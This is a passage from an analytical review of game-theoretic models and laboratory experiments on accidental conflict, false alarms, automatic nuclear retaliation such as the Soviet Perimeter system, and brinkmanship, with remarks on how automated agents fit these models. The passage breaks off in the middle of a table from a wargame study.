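The same scheme works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players see the same alarm, which goes off with probability *d* if one of them strikes and π if both hold. After an alarm, both strike for *K* rounds and then return to holding. A player that cheats gains 2 immediately but raises the chance of an alarm by *d* − π. Each alarm replaces *K* rounds at the long-run average payoff with *K* rounds at 1. For patient players, cheating does not pay as long as

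*K* ≥ 1 / (*d* − 2π).

If the alarm catches half of all strikes, the requirements are as follows.

| False-alarm rate π | Rounds of punishment needed | Share of time spent on punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 4 | 28.6% |
| 20% | 10 | 66.7% |
| 25% or more | No length is enough | – |

In the one-encounter deterrence game, a defender that knew every alarm was false would not retaliate. In the repeated game, players retaliate even when they know an alarm was false, because each expects the other to strike for the next *K* rounds, and striking is the best response to that. Unlike under tit for tat, peace also becomes smoothly more common as false alarms become rarer, because the punishment ends after a fixed time that both players know.

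This depends on both players seeing the alarm. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe what happens when they don't, using a repeated version of Wolitzky's game between a claimant and a responder who sees the claim only roughly. Schelling had argued that a defender should set a tripwire and fight whenever it is crossed. In his example, America had to defend California because surrendering it would lead the Soviet Union to expect that it could take Oregon and Florida too. A tripwire can keep the risk of conflict arbitrarily low if both sides see the same signal, extreme signals are informative enough and both sides are patient.

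If only the responder sees the signal, it has reason to ignore a bad reading, since the claimant probably kept to the agreement. The claimant cannot observe this leniency, so it has no consequences, but a claimant that expects leniency will take more. As a result, the responder gains nothing in any equilibrium within a large class of strategies.

### Errors that only one side sees

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study misreadings between rivals that would both prefer peace. Their model repeats a version of the standoff game in which one side moves first and the other sees a signal of that move before replying. The sides swap roles every round, and the first mover does not see the reply. A hold looks like a strike with probability π, but a strike never looks like a hold. Each side also thinks there is some chance, called *mistrust*, that its rival is a hostile type that always strikes. For simplicity,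 each side cares only about the current round.

With the standoff payoffs *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 4, 5% mistrust and a 1% chance of misreading, a side that moves first should hold as long as it puts the chance that its rival is hostile below about 19%. If A holds in the first round and B misreads this as a strike, then by Bayes' rule B will think there is an 84% chance that A is hostile.

If both sides can see the signal, A knows that B has misread it. When B strikes in the next round, A understands why and does not become more suspicious. A keeps holding whenever it moves first, until B reads one of its moves correctly. Since a hostile side never holds, that correct reading settles B's doubts, and two peaceful sides are certain to reach lasting peace eventually.

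If only B sees the signal, A finds B's strike much harder to excuse. B may have misread round one, or A may have misread round two, but A still thinks there is a 73% chance that B is hostile. A therefore strikes in round three. B learns nothing from this, because A would have struck whether it was peaceful or hostile. Neither side gets new evidence after that, so they fight in every later round. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a *conflict trap*.

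A conflict trap is permanent but can be unlikely. If B reads the first move correctly, B knows for certain that A is peaceful, and B keeps holding whenever it moves first. Sooner or later A reads one of these moves correctly too. A trap therefore requires a misreading in the first round. That misreading has probability π, so traps become rarer in proportion as misreadings do.

### Rarer errors, longer conflicts

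That reassuring result depends on memory. Acemoglu and Wolitzky next assume that each side remembers only the last signal it saw, though it knows how many rounds have passed. They have in mind successive generations of two groups, but an agent that restarts with a record of only its rival's latest move would be in the same position. A side that sees a strike therefore cannot tell whether its rival is hostile or someone misread a move long ago.

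One misreading still starts a conflict, but the conflict cannot last forever. By round *n*, the probability that two peaceful sides have fallen into conflict by accident is 1 − (1 − π)^*n*. As this probability rises, a side can learn less about its rival from a strike, until eventually the side moving first takes the risk of holding. If its rival is peaceful and reads the move correctly, peace returns until the next misreading, which creates a *conflict cycle*.

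With 5% mistrust and the same payoffs, the equilibrium gives these figures for two sides that are both peaceful.

| Chance of misreading a hold | Rounds between attempts at peace | Long-run share of rounds in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 12.0% |
| 0.1% | 238 | 11.1% |
| 0.01% | 2,366 | 11.0% |
| 0.0001% | about 236,000 | 10.9% |

When misreadings are ten times rarer, conflicts start about a tenth as often. But a perceived strike is then stronger evidence of hostility, so about ten times as many rounds pass before an agent risks holding again. The two effects almost cancel, so the share of time in conflict stays near 11% however rare misreadings become.

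Mistrust has a much larger effect. When misreadings are extremely rare, reducing mistrust from 5% to 1% cuts the share of rounds in conflict from 10.9% to 2.0%, and reducing it to 0.1% cuts the share to 0.2%. Conflict disappears if mistrust and misreadings both vanish. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that a mediator who only helps rivals read each other more accurately may achieve little, because the remaining conflicts will last longer. A mediator can do more by reducing mistrust or by helping each side recognise when the other has misread it. For automated agents, a shared record of what each side's sensors reported could help them recognise these misreadings, if both sides believed the record.

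These findings contradict an influential conclusion by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who modelled a single encounter. Kydd found that "tragic" conflicts, between sides that both want peace, are likely to be a small proportion of all conflicts, especially as information improves. The single-round version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game supports this conclusion. With 5% mistrust on each side, tragic conflicts make up 8.5% of all conflicts when misreadings occur 1% of the time, and 0.9% when they occur 0.1% of the time. In the repeated game with one-round memory, tragic conflicts account for about half of all rounds in conflict at either rate.

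Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrate the cycles with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought seven civil wars between 1851 and 1902. Violence returned in the 1940s, and hard-line leaders, not newly moderate ones, negotiated the power-sharing agreement of 1957. The pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence for the mechanism, because the Conservatives also feared that the Liberals would soon be strong enough to exclude them from power permanently.

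Peace attempts come at regular times because players count rounds. Without a count, the cycles become irregular but do not disappear. One-round memory is an extreme assumption, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky expect beliefs to keep straying from the truth even with unlimited memory if a side's type can change. An update to a rival's software could be such a change, because the old version's restraint would no longer prove that the new one is peaceful. The assumption that strikes never look like holds makes the results more pessimistic. If agents sometimes mistook a strike for a hold, they would occasionally end a conflict by accident, as mistaken holds do under tit for tat.

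### When more weapons make peace less stable

Conflict can also begin without anyone misreading a move, if the sides have slightly different information about the value of peace. Chassang and Padró I Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk*, study two groups that decide each period whether to attack, with peace continuing until one does. Let *V* be the value of lasting peace, *F* the payoff from a surprise attack, *S* the payoff of its victim, and *W* the payoff when both attack at once.

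If both groups know all the payoffs, peace is an equilibrium whenever *V* is at least *F*. Only the *predatory* motive, the temptation to attack a peaceful rival, matters. As in the usual argument for deterrence, more weapons make war more destructive, which lowers *F* and makes peace easier to sustain.

Now suppose the value of peace varies and each group estimates it with a tiny private error. A group will hold only if its estimate is above some cutoff. At exactly that cutoff, it thinks its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so it sees roughly an even chance of attack. Holding then earns (*V* + *S*)/2 and attacking earns (*F* + *W*)/2. When the two groups are equally armed, peace therefore survives only if

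*V* − *F* > *W* − *S*.

The right-hand side is the *preemptive* motive, or how much a group gains by attacking a rival that is about to attack. It matters even when the errors are so small that a surprise attack almost never happens. The condition holds exactly when restraint is risk-dominant, which is not the case in the standoff game.

More weapons lower *F*, *W* and *S*, but not necessarily by the same amount. The following invented payoffs, with *V* = 10, show how a larger arsenal can undermine peace and a still larger one restore it.

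| Weapons | *F* | *W* | *S* | *V* − *F* | *W* − *S* | Peace with shared information | Peace with slightly different information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Moderate | 7 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Very many | −50 | −51 | −52 | 60 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Moderate weapons hurt the victim of a surprise attack far more than the attacker, so each side has more reason to strike first. With enough weapons, war ruins everyone no matter who starts it, so this reason disappears. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest in a 2008 working paper that this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have prevented direct war between the superpowers while semi-automatic weapons fuelled civil wars in Africa. The contrast is suggestive, but those conflicts differ in many other ways.

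Unequal strength can also help keep the peace. A much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one gains little by launching one. The weaker group still needs enough weapons to deter an attack. Even peacekeepers who arrive late may help, because they limit the losses of a group that is attacked first. With shared information, their expected arrival would only make attacking more tempting, because it would shorten the war that follows.

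### What happens as errors become rare

Some of these results approach error-free peace smoothly as the error rate falls, while others change abruptly between no errors and almost none.

| Setting | Result as errors become extremely rare |
|---|---|
| Tit for tat, with errors in both directions | Both sides hold in only 25% of rounds |
| Generous tit for tat or Pavlov | Both sides hold in almost every round |
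| Contrite tit for tat | The same, if the only errors are malfunctions |
| Alarms that both sides see | Punishment takes up almost no time |
| Private false alarms, full memory | The chance of a conflict trap approaches zero |
| Private false alarms, one-round memory | Conflict takes up about 11% of rounds at 5% mistrust |
| Slightly different information about the value of peace | Peace survives only if it is risk-dominant |

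The figures for tit for tat and conflict cycles are long-run averages, and with rare errors the long run takes a long time to arrive. Two tit-for-tat agents that start in peace are both holding after *n* rounds with probability

((1 + (1 − 2ε)^*n*) / 2)².

If each errs once in a million rounds, this probability is 98% after 10,000 rounds, 83% after 100,000 and 32% after a million. If errors were ten times rarer, the same decline would take ten times as many rounds. For governments that face one crisis a year, that delay could be longer than the governments will exist. Agents that interact a million times a year would reach 32% after ten years instead of one, but if they also interacted ten times as often, they would again reach it after one year.

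In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, waiting offers no such protection. From the first round, each side fears a surprise attack, so peace can fail before anyone has made a mistake.

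## Theory: automatic retaliation and threats that rely on chance

Automatic retaliation can make a threat credible even if the defender would rather not carry it out, but an automatic system may also retaliate when nobody has attacked. Some theorists treat the chance of an accident as useful, because a rival that fears an accidental war may hold back even if the defender would never start one deliberately.

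### When automation pays

In the sequential threat game, an attack costs the defender 2 if it accepts the loss and 10 if it retaliates. Suppose that without automation an attack comes with probability *a* in any year, so the defender loses 2*a* a year on average. With automatic retaliation that every attacker believes in, no attack comes, but the system launches by mistake with yearly probability *f*, at a cost of 10. Automation pays only if 10*f* is less than 2*a*, which means

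*f* < *a*/5.

If *a* is 1%, *f* must be below 0.2%, or one false launch in 500 years. If the loss from a false launch is 1,000 instead of 10, the limit is 0.002%, or one in 50,000 years. An agent that makes a million independent decisions a year would need an error rate per decision below one in 500 million to meet the first limit and below one in 50 billion to meet the second.

Nobody could confirm such rates by waiting, because it would take about 1,500 years without a false launch to show with 95% confidence that the yearly rate is below 0.2%. Warning systems also create many opportunities for error. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reports that American centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year in 1979 and 1980 to assess possible missile launches, and judged fewer than 100 a year potentially threatening. An automatic system that faced 100 such alarms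 a year would meet the 0.2% limit only if it launched in response to no more than one in 50,000.

The condition also assumes that automation prevents every attack. Any attack that still happens leads to war, with a loss of 10 instead of 2. If a fraction *u* of attacks still happen, automation reduces expected losses only if *f* < *a*(0.2 − *u*). At *u* = 10%, the limit on *f* halves. At *u* = 20%, automation does not reduce expected losses even if the system never errs. If the loss from war is 1,000, automation has to prevent more than 99.8% of attacks. That is a lot to expect, given that the British parliamentarians in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey did not, on average, find an automated threat more believable.

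### Perimeter

The Soviet system Perimeter dealt with a different weakness, the risk that a first strike would kill everyone able to order retaliation. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes it as "partially automatic" and says it went on combat duty in 1985, after Colonel Valery Yarynich fixed its faults.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains how Perimeter fitted into the Soviet launch procedure. In peacetime the missile forces could not physically carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for the order. Since this command did not itself order a launch, leaders could send it in response to a warning they did not fully trust. It also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch, but only if nuclear explosions had occurred and the post had lost contact with both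 the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Perimeter's command missiles could then transmit the order directly to individual silos.

Accounts differ on how much choice the people at the reserve post had. Drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else was automatic. Blair also describes a test on 13 November 1984 in which a radio station sent a launch order to a command missile, which relayed it in flight to a second missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched. The test showed that the relay could work without local crews, but it did not show whether the team at the start could have refused.

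Podvig considers the operators' autonomy unknown. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a "threatening period" after warning the adversary. The idea lacked support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. This is more direct evidence about the launch decision than the 1984 test, so Perimeter most likely automated the transmission of the order but left the decision to a person. That could matter a great deal, because a person might hold back in a situation that a program's designers had not thought of. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have left even a single nuclear explosion unanswered, on the assumption that it was an accident.

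Requiring several conditions at once should make false launches much rarer. Suppose that sensors wrongly report explosions on one day in a thousand, that links to the leadership fail on one day in a thousand, and that the preliminary command is in force on one day in a hundred. If these events are independent, the chance that all three coincide in a given year is about 0.0004%, well below the stricter limit of 0.002%. But a single fault could cause both a false report of explosions and a loss of contact. If that happened on just one day in 100,000, the yearly chance would rise to about 0.004%. Leaders are also most likely to send the preliminary command in a crisis, which is when Blair expected the risk of an accident to increase.

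Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. This was a target rather than a measured probability, and it did not cover a launch by an authorised system that followed its rules but acted on false information.

Perimeter may also have prevented accidents, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths can wait for proof of an attack. If leaders without such a system would launch by mistake with yearly probability *h*, the limit on *f* rises from *a*/5 to *a*/5 + *h*. It is harder to argue that Perimeter made Soviet threats more credible, since the Soviet Union did not try to explain its launch procedures to the United States.

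A state can also keep retaliation possible by delegating it to people. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Delegating to people avoids relying on a machine's judgement, but the threat's credibility depends on the commanders' willingness to carry it out.

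### Threatening a chance of war

A defender can reduce false launches without improving its sensors. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling shows that when a threat might fail or go off by accident, the best threat is often the smallest one that still deters. The attacker in the sequential game gains 1 from an unpunished attack and loses 10 from a punished one, so a 10% chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. The defender could therefore add a random device that blocks nine launches in ten, whether the alarm is true or false. A system that launches falsely in 1% of years fails the 0.2% test, but adding the device would cut that rate to 0.1% and let it pass.

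The same method works in theory when each side loses 1,000 in a war. A 0.11% chance of retaliation then deters the attacker, and false launches occur in 0.0011% of years. However, the attacker has to believe that retaliation is that likely and decide based on average outcomes, and some governments might accept a one-in-900 risk of annihilation. The defender also has to know what the attacker stands to gain. If an unpunished attack is worth 5 instead of 1, a 10% chance of retaliation no longer deters the attacker, and the chance has to be at least 33%.

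Schelling's better-known idea is the "threat that leaves something to chance", which needs no automatic device. An act of aggression puts forces on alert and leaves leaders short of time, so a false alarm or a panicked decision may start a war that neither side wants. The threat is credible because the aggressor runs this risk even if the defender would never choose to retaliate. Troops too weak to stop an invasion may likewise deter it, because any fighting could grow into a larger war. If one act of aggression does not lead to war, that does not show the threat was empty, because the threat was only that war might follow.

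*Brinkmanship* is the deliberate creation of such a risk. Suppose the defender can respond to an attack by sending in troops, which will lead to war with probability 15% unless the attacker withdraws. An attacker that stays gets 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65 on average, so it should withdraw. Even if the defender had to bear the full 15% risk before the attacker left, it would lose 1.5 on average, less than the 2 it would lose by giving way. The defender would therefore be willing to send in troops, even though it would give way if the only alternative were certain war.

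With these payoffs, any risk between 9.1% and 20% works. Below 9.1% the attacker should stay, and above 20% the defender should accept the loss. Each limit is that side's *resolve*, the greatest risk of disaster it would run to avoid conceding. If the attacker gained 3 instead of 1, its limit would be 23%, and brinkmanship would favour the attacker. When neither side knows the other's limit, each may keep raising the risk, hoping the other will stop first, and some of these contests will end in disaster.

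The political scientist Robert Powell built formal models of such contests. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) points out that standard accounts give military strength almost no role, and adds a trade-off in which using more force also increases the risk of disaster. The more likely it is that the defender has greater resolve, the less force the challenger uses. Powell finds that when extra force adds more risk, conflict at high levels of violence becomes less likely but conflict at lower levels becomes more likely, which political scientists call the stability–instability paradox.

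### Could automated agents provide the chance?

Schelling's ideal instrument was a black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day and sets off total war with a probability both sides know. The box runs until the target complies, and its owner cannot stop it. Suppose the daily risk is 1%, and the target would lose 10 units from war and 1 from conceding. Waiting another day makes sense only if the owner has more than about a 9% chance of backing down that day. If the owner cannot back down, the target should concede at once. For this reason, Schelling thought a more automatic device might be less risky.

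Automated agents can also act without a fresh decision, but their errors are a poor substitute for the roulette wheel because the odds are harder to know. A developer can estimate an agent's error rate from tests, but a crisis may present situations unlike any tested. The rival also has little reason to trust the developer's published figure, since the agent's owner gains from exaggerating the danger during a crisis and playing it down at other times.

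The risk also has to fall when the rival complies. Suppose an agent starts a war by mistake with probability *f*₀ if the rival refrains and *f*₁ if it attacks. The rival gets −10*f*₀ on average by refraining and 1 − 11*f*₁ by attacking, so it refrains only if

*f*₁ > (1 + 10*f*₀) / 11.

If *f*₀ is 5%, *f*₁ must exceed 13.6%. If the two rates are equal, the errors do not deter, however common they are. A software fault that depends on how long the system has been running, like the Patriot's, is an error of this kind.

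A rival needs time to comply, and it may have too little when agents act quickly. If an agent makes one decision a second during a crisis, and each decision has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war, the accumulated risk passes 20% after 223 seconds. The rival then has less than four minutes to notice the danger, reach a decision and withdraw before the risk exceeds what the defender would have accepted. An automated rival could respond faster, but only if its designers gave it a rule for conceding. If both sides start unstoppable boxes with incompatible demands, each with a 1% daily risk, the chance of war reaches 50% within 35 days.

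Human leaders differ in how they handle mounting risk. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue in *International Security* that chance gives a state leverage through its leaders' tolerance for risk, emotional self-control and resilience. A program that doesn't account for mounting risk won't concede because of it, so brinkmanship would have to influence the people who can overrule the program.

### Why accident risk may require larger armies

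*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) shows that a state may need more conventional forces, rather than fewer, if the fear of accidents deters attacks. In its model, the defender first chooses how heavily to arm, which determines its probability *p* of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to try to take something that both sides value but neither would deliberately start a nuclear war over. If the challenger tries, the defender either gives way or fights.

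A war lasts until one side wins or an accident turns it nuclear. Accidents occur at a rate *n*, which is higher for states that rely on faulty automated launch systems. Conventional victory occurs at a rate α/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is lowest when the sides are evenly matched, so those wars last longest and leave the most time for an accident.

Deterrence requires the defender to be willing to fight and the challenger to prefer not to. Let *v* be the value of the prize, *c* the cost of fighting per unit of time and *N* the cost of nuclear war, all the same for both sides. The defender is willing to fight if

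*p* ≥ 1 − α*v* / (*c* + *nN*),

and the challenger prefers not to fight if

*p* ≥ α*v* / (*c* + *nN*).

Both conditions must hold, so the defender needs enough forces to meet the stricter one. A higher accident rate makes the defender's condition harder to meet and the challenger's condition easier. The table uses invented values, with α = 1, *c* = 2 and *N* = 100.

| Accident rate *n* | Chance that an even war turns nuclear | Required *p*, less valuable prize (*v* = 0.8) | Required *p*, more valuable prize (*v* = 1.5) |
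|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 73% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.5% | 80% | 62.5% |
| 0.04 | 1.0% | 87% | 75% |

For the less valuable prize, the main obstacle to deterrence is the defender's reluctance to fight. Accident risk increases that reluctance, so the defender needs a better chance of winning to remain willing to fight. For the more valuable prize, the obstacle at first is the challenger's eagerness, which a small risk of accidents reduces. Once *n* exceeds 0.01, the defender's reluctance becomes the obstacle for this prize too, and at 0.04 the defender needs as many forces as it did without any risk.

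Schram suggests that nuclear risk therefore helped the West defend West Germany, which both sides valued highly, but that using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam might have required even more American troops. Accident risk may thus make extra forces necessary even if no accident happens. In the model, a higher accident rate always makes war less likely, but this is partly because some defenders give way, so successful challenges can become more common.

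Schram and Powell disagree about how states fight when accidents are possible. In Powell's model, more force always means more risk, so states show restraint, as in the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan. In Schram's model, overwhelming force can reduce the risk by ending a war quickly. Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops to surround Budapest in 1956 and crushed the Hungarian revolution within days. One case for each model cannot show which is right, and the Soviet Union had other reasons to want a quick victory. For automated agents, a short war may also be no safer than a long one, because the number of chances to err depends on how many decisions the agents make, not how long they fight.

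### Can errors be worth having?

Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, argue that the theory of brinkmanship lacks empirical support. They point out that Soviet and American leaders were extremely cautious in the worst crises of the Cold War, and that theorists never specified how events would get out of control. Their own theory attributes the danger mainly to the opponent's deliberate threats. The leaders' caution counts against the idea that governments like to gamble with war. But it doesn't rule out that fear of an accidental war deterred them, because that fear would also have made them cautious.

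*Threading the Needle* (2025) offers another explanation of how states coerce nuclear-armed opponents. A challenger succeeds partly because it has a limited conventional option that can achieve its military aim without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. In this account, the challenger tries to keep the risk of accidental war low, and an error-prone launch system would only hinder it.

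Even if the fear of accidents does deter attacks, automation must still prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose attacks would otherwise come in 1% of years and the risk of accidental war prevents all of them. For the system to be worth having, that risk must be below 0.2% in a year without an attack and above about 9.3% after an attack. If each side's loss from war is 1,000, the thresholds are 0.002% and 0.10%. In both cases, the system has to be roughly 50 times as likely to start a war after an attack as in a whole year without one. Ordinary malfunctions are unlikely to produce so large a difference, and false alarms tend to occur when tension is high, whoever caused it. A defender that wants to threaten a chance of war would do better to use a random device whose odds its rival can inspect, and to make the rest of the system as reliable as possible.

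## Experiments with people

In a laboratory, experimenters set the payoffs and sometimes the error rate, so they can test whether people behave as the theories predict. Experiments with people cannot measure how often machines err. But people choose which machines to deploy and what rules to give them, and some experiments study those choices directly.

### Errors that follow the payoffs

To test quantal response equilibrium (QRE), Holt and Palfrey paired 96 students at the University of Virginia as attackers and defenders. In each round, the attacker chose one of two attacks while the defender chose which to guard against. Attack 2 always earned the attacker 40 cents if the defender guarded against it and 70 cents if not. Each pair played 20 rounds with a weak version of attack 1 and 20 with a strong version, and the students earned about $30 each.

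| Attack 1 earns, against right / wrong defence | Use of attack 1: Nash | Use of attack 1: QRE | Use of attack 1: observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 cents (first group) | 33% | 36% | 33% |
| 60 / 120 cents (first group) | 33% | 59% | 59% |
| 30 / 60 cents (second group) | 50% | 41% | 49% |
| 60 / 120 cents (second group) | 33% | 59% | 63% |

In the first group, the strong version of attack 1 earned 40 cents more against either defence. Defenders adjusted too little to cancel this advantage. They guarded against attack 1 in 81% of rounds, up from 59%, while Nash equilibrium predicts a rise from 44% to 89%. Of the 24 attackers, 18 exploited this by using attack 1 more often when it was stronger. In the second group, attack 1 became more common when both payoffs were doubled, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts it would become less common.

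The QRE column uses the same precision for everyone, λ = 0.70 per 10 cents. A student with this precision picks the better of two options 67% of the time if it is worth 10 cents more, and 97% of the time if it is worth 50 cents more. Nash equilibrium is closer in the third row, but QRE has the advantage of predicting the direction of both changes correctly.

In this zero-sum game, one player gains whatever the other loses, so there is no peace that both want to keep. The experiment therefore supports QRE's account of errors but does not test whether errors make mutual restraint collapse. If the same precision applied in the standoff game, a peaceful equilibrium would exist only if each unit of payoff were worth at least $1.35. This figure is a rough guide at best, because precision can differ between games.

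An estimate from one experiment can be useful in another. Holt and Palfrey describe a study by Yang and colleagues, who used a λ of 0.76 from earlier work to plan how three patrols should cover eight entrances to Los Angeles airport. When 40 paid volunteers played the attackers, the plan that allowed for their errors usually stopped more attacks than the alternatives.

### Striking out of fear

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) tested whether mutual fear would lead people to attack. In their game, two players earned money over many rounds and either could strike at any time. The victim lost all past earnings and most future income, and could no longer strike back. The striker gained only safety. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite from fear of the other player's spite, and to examine the effect of trust. They found no pure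 spite but a strong fear of it, and much less hostility when players trusted each other. According to *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), fear led up to 80% of players to strike.

In *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013), two players each received 1,500 yen and had a minute in which they could press a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen to cut the other player's total by 1,000 yen and disable the other's button. About half the players pressed it. When only one player had a working button, and so had nothing to fear, one of 26 pressed it. A spiteful player could do the same harm in both versions, so fear explains most of the difference.

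Simunovic writes in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the experiments, that players had "no reasonable expectation" that the other would want to attack. The results suggest that their fear was justified, because so many others shared it. If two players who both press are equally likely to be first, pressing earns more on average whenever the chance that the other will press exceeds 18.2%. With half the players pressing, those who pressed could expect 1,175 yen and those who held back only 1,000.

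In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University, but reduced the harm an attack caused.

| | Original game | Milder game |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's payoff if neither presses | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen |
| Payoff from pressing first | 1,400 yen | 900 yen |
| Victim's payoff | 500 yen | 500 yen |
| Break-even attack rate | 18.2% | 33.3% |
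| Observed attack rate | about 50%, then 30% in a second experiment | 19.3% |

In the milder game, the attack rate was below the break-even rate, so players who held back did better on average. This fits the idea that the break-even rate matters, but the games also differed in their time limits and starting sums. The milder game also showed a sex difference that nobody had predicted, with 30% of men pressing the button but only 5% of women. The earlier experiments found no clear difference between the sexes.

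Questionnaires support the explanation based on fear. Players who pressed had worried more beforehand that the other would press first (an average of 5.5 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale). Only five of the 176 players said that a successful strike would satisfy them more than mutual restraint. The experimenters had also grouped players by which of two painters they preferred, but whether the opponent was in the same group made no difference to the attack rate.

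The 30% rate in the second experiment is hard to reconcile with QRE. At that rate, pressing earned more on average than holding back, so regular QRE predicts that more than half the players would press. Perhaps some disliked harming a stranger, or did not expect so many attacks. QRE assumes that players know how often others err, but these students played only once and had no chance to learn this.

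These experiments show what students expect of one another. An automated agent's design or training could lead it to expect far more or far fewer attacks than students do.

### Hidden weapons and small advantages

A successful striker in these games faces no retaliation. Abbink and colleagues added retaliation by letting players buy weapons. They recruited 228 students in Australia, who played in pairs for 13 rounds and earned 31.50 Australian dollars on average. In most rounds each player earned between $1.70 and $3.40 and could buy one "rocket" for $1. A strike cost $1.50 and ruined the player with fewer rockets, even if that player had launched it. If both had the same number, it ruined both. A ruined player lost all past earnings from the rounds and 90% of future earnings. Players who cared only about money, and expected the same of each other, would never buy a rocket or strike.

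| Version | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 |
| Rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 |
| Visible, and one player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 |
| Same head start, but the players can also trade | 7 of 26 |

Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer, although players spent about as much on rockets as when they were visible. When rockets were visible, players struck only when they were ahead, and 13 of the 17 pairs that became unequal ended in a strike. In the other 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round and nobody struck. When rockets were hidden, 16 pairs became unequal without knowing it, and none of them ended in a strike. Secrecy deterred strikes because players who were ahead could not be sure that they were.

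This does not contradict the theoretical result that a commitment must be visible to deter. Both players knew that equal arsenals would ruin them, and the only thing hidden was who had the advantage. Real rivals also spy on each other, which these players could not do. Fear was also not the only possible motive for striking. A player who expected to keep buying rockets for two more rounds could save money by paying $1.50 to end the race.

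With hidden rockets, deterrence prevented most deliberate strikes, and one of the three strikes that still occurred was an accident. The player admitted afterwards to striking by mistake in the first round, which ruined both players. The experimenters had spent about 25 minutes of each session making sure everyone understood the rules, because nobody could undo such a mistake.

The half-rocket advantage had the opposite effect to secrecy, since one player was always ahead and both knew it. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, by contrast, unequal strength can help keep the peace if the gap is large. The experiment gives this some support. Of the nine unequal pairs that stayed at peace, seven had a gap of at least one and a half rockets, while 15 of the 21 strikes came at a gap of only half a rocket. But nine of those strikes came in the first round, before any pair could open a wider gap,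 so the pattern may exaggerate the benefit of a large lead.

### Responding to accidental strikes

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, theory predicts that tit for tat does badly when players make mistakes. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people play under these conditions. They had 384 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, play a series of these games, each with a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. In most sessions, a computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. These errors are malfunctions in the terms used here. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's.

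Players held back in 49–61% of rounds when peace could be an equilibrium and in 32% when it could not. Under the payoffs most favourable to peace, an error rate of 1/16 did no visible harm. Players held back 82% of the time at that rate and 78% without errors, but only 59% at a rate of 1/8.

The main change was that players became lenient. After a partner's first strike, they held back 63–77% of the time in the noisy games where peace could be an equilibrium, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. Many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. This makes sense at an error rate of 1/8, because a partner who always means to hold back has a 1/8 chance of striking by accident in any given round, but only a 1/64 chance of doing so in both that round and the next.

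The evidence for forgiveness, meaning that a player holds again after peace has broken down, is weaker. Players forgave 18–33% of the time with errors and 6–28% of the time without, so the ranges overlap.

Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated which of 20 strategies people were using. Few played tit for tat or Pavlov. The most common peaceful strategies waited for two or three strikes before responding, and some of these then returned to peace while others never did. Lenient strategies were among the most successful wherever peace could be an equilibrium, but always striking was the most common and most profitable strategy where it could not. Another team repeated the experiment in 2016, and FORRT, an organisation that tracks replications, lists it as a successful replication.

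Leniency was practical because one strike took at most 8 points, or about 27 cents, from a player who was holding. A country that expects a nuclear strike to destroy its forces cannot wait for a second one before it responds. Leniency is more practical against cyberattacks or price cuts, where the victim can survive the first attack. Designers could also program an automated agent to be lenient, but a rival that knew the rule could strike every other round without provoking a response.

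The experiment also shows why very small error rates are hard to test with human players. The players made about 33,000 decisions in total. If the computer had reversed one move in a million, there would have been only a 3% chance of seeing at least one error.

### Decisions to automate

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Some teams had a cyberweapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Others were in both situations, or neither. The teams first planned a response to the seizure of a border region, and then to a full invasion by the neighbour, which was considering a nuclear attack.

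| Team's situation | Nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Use of nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
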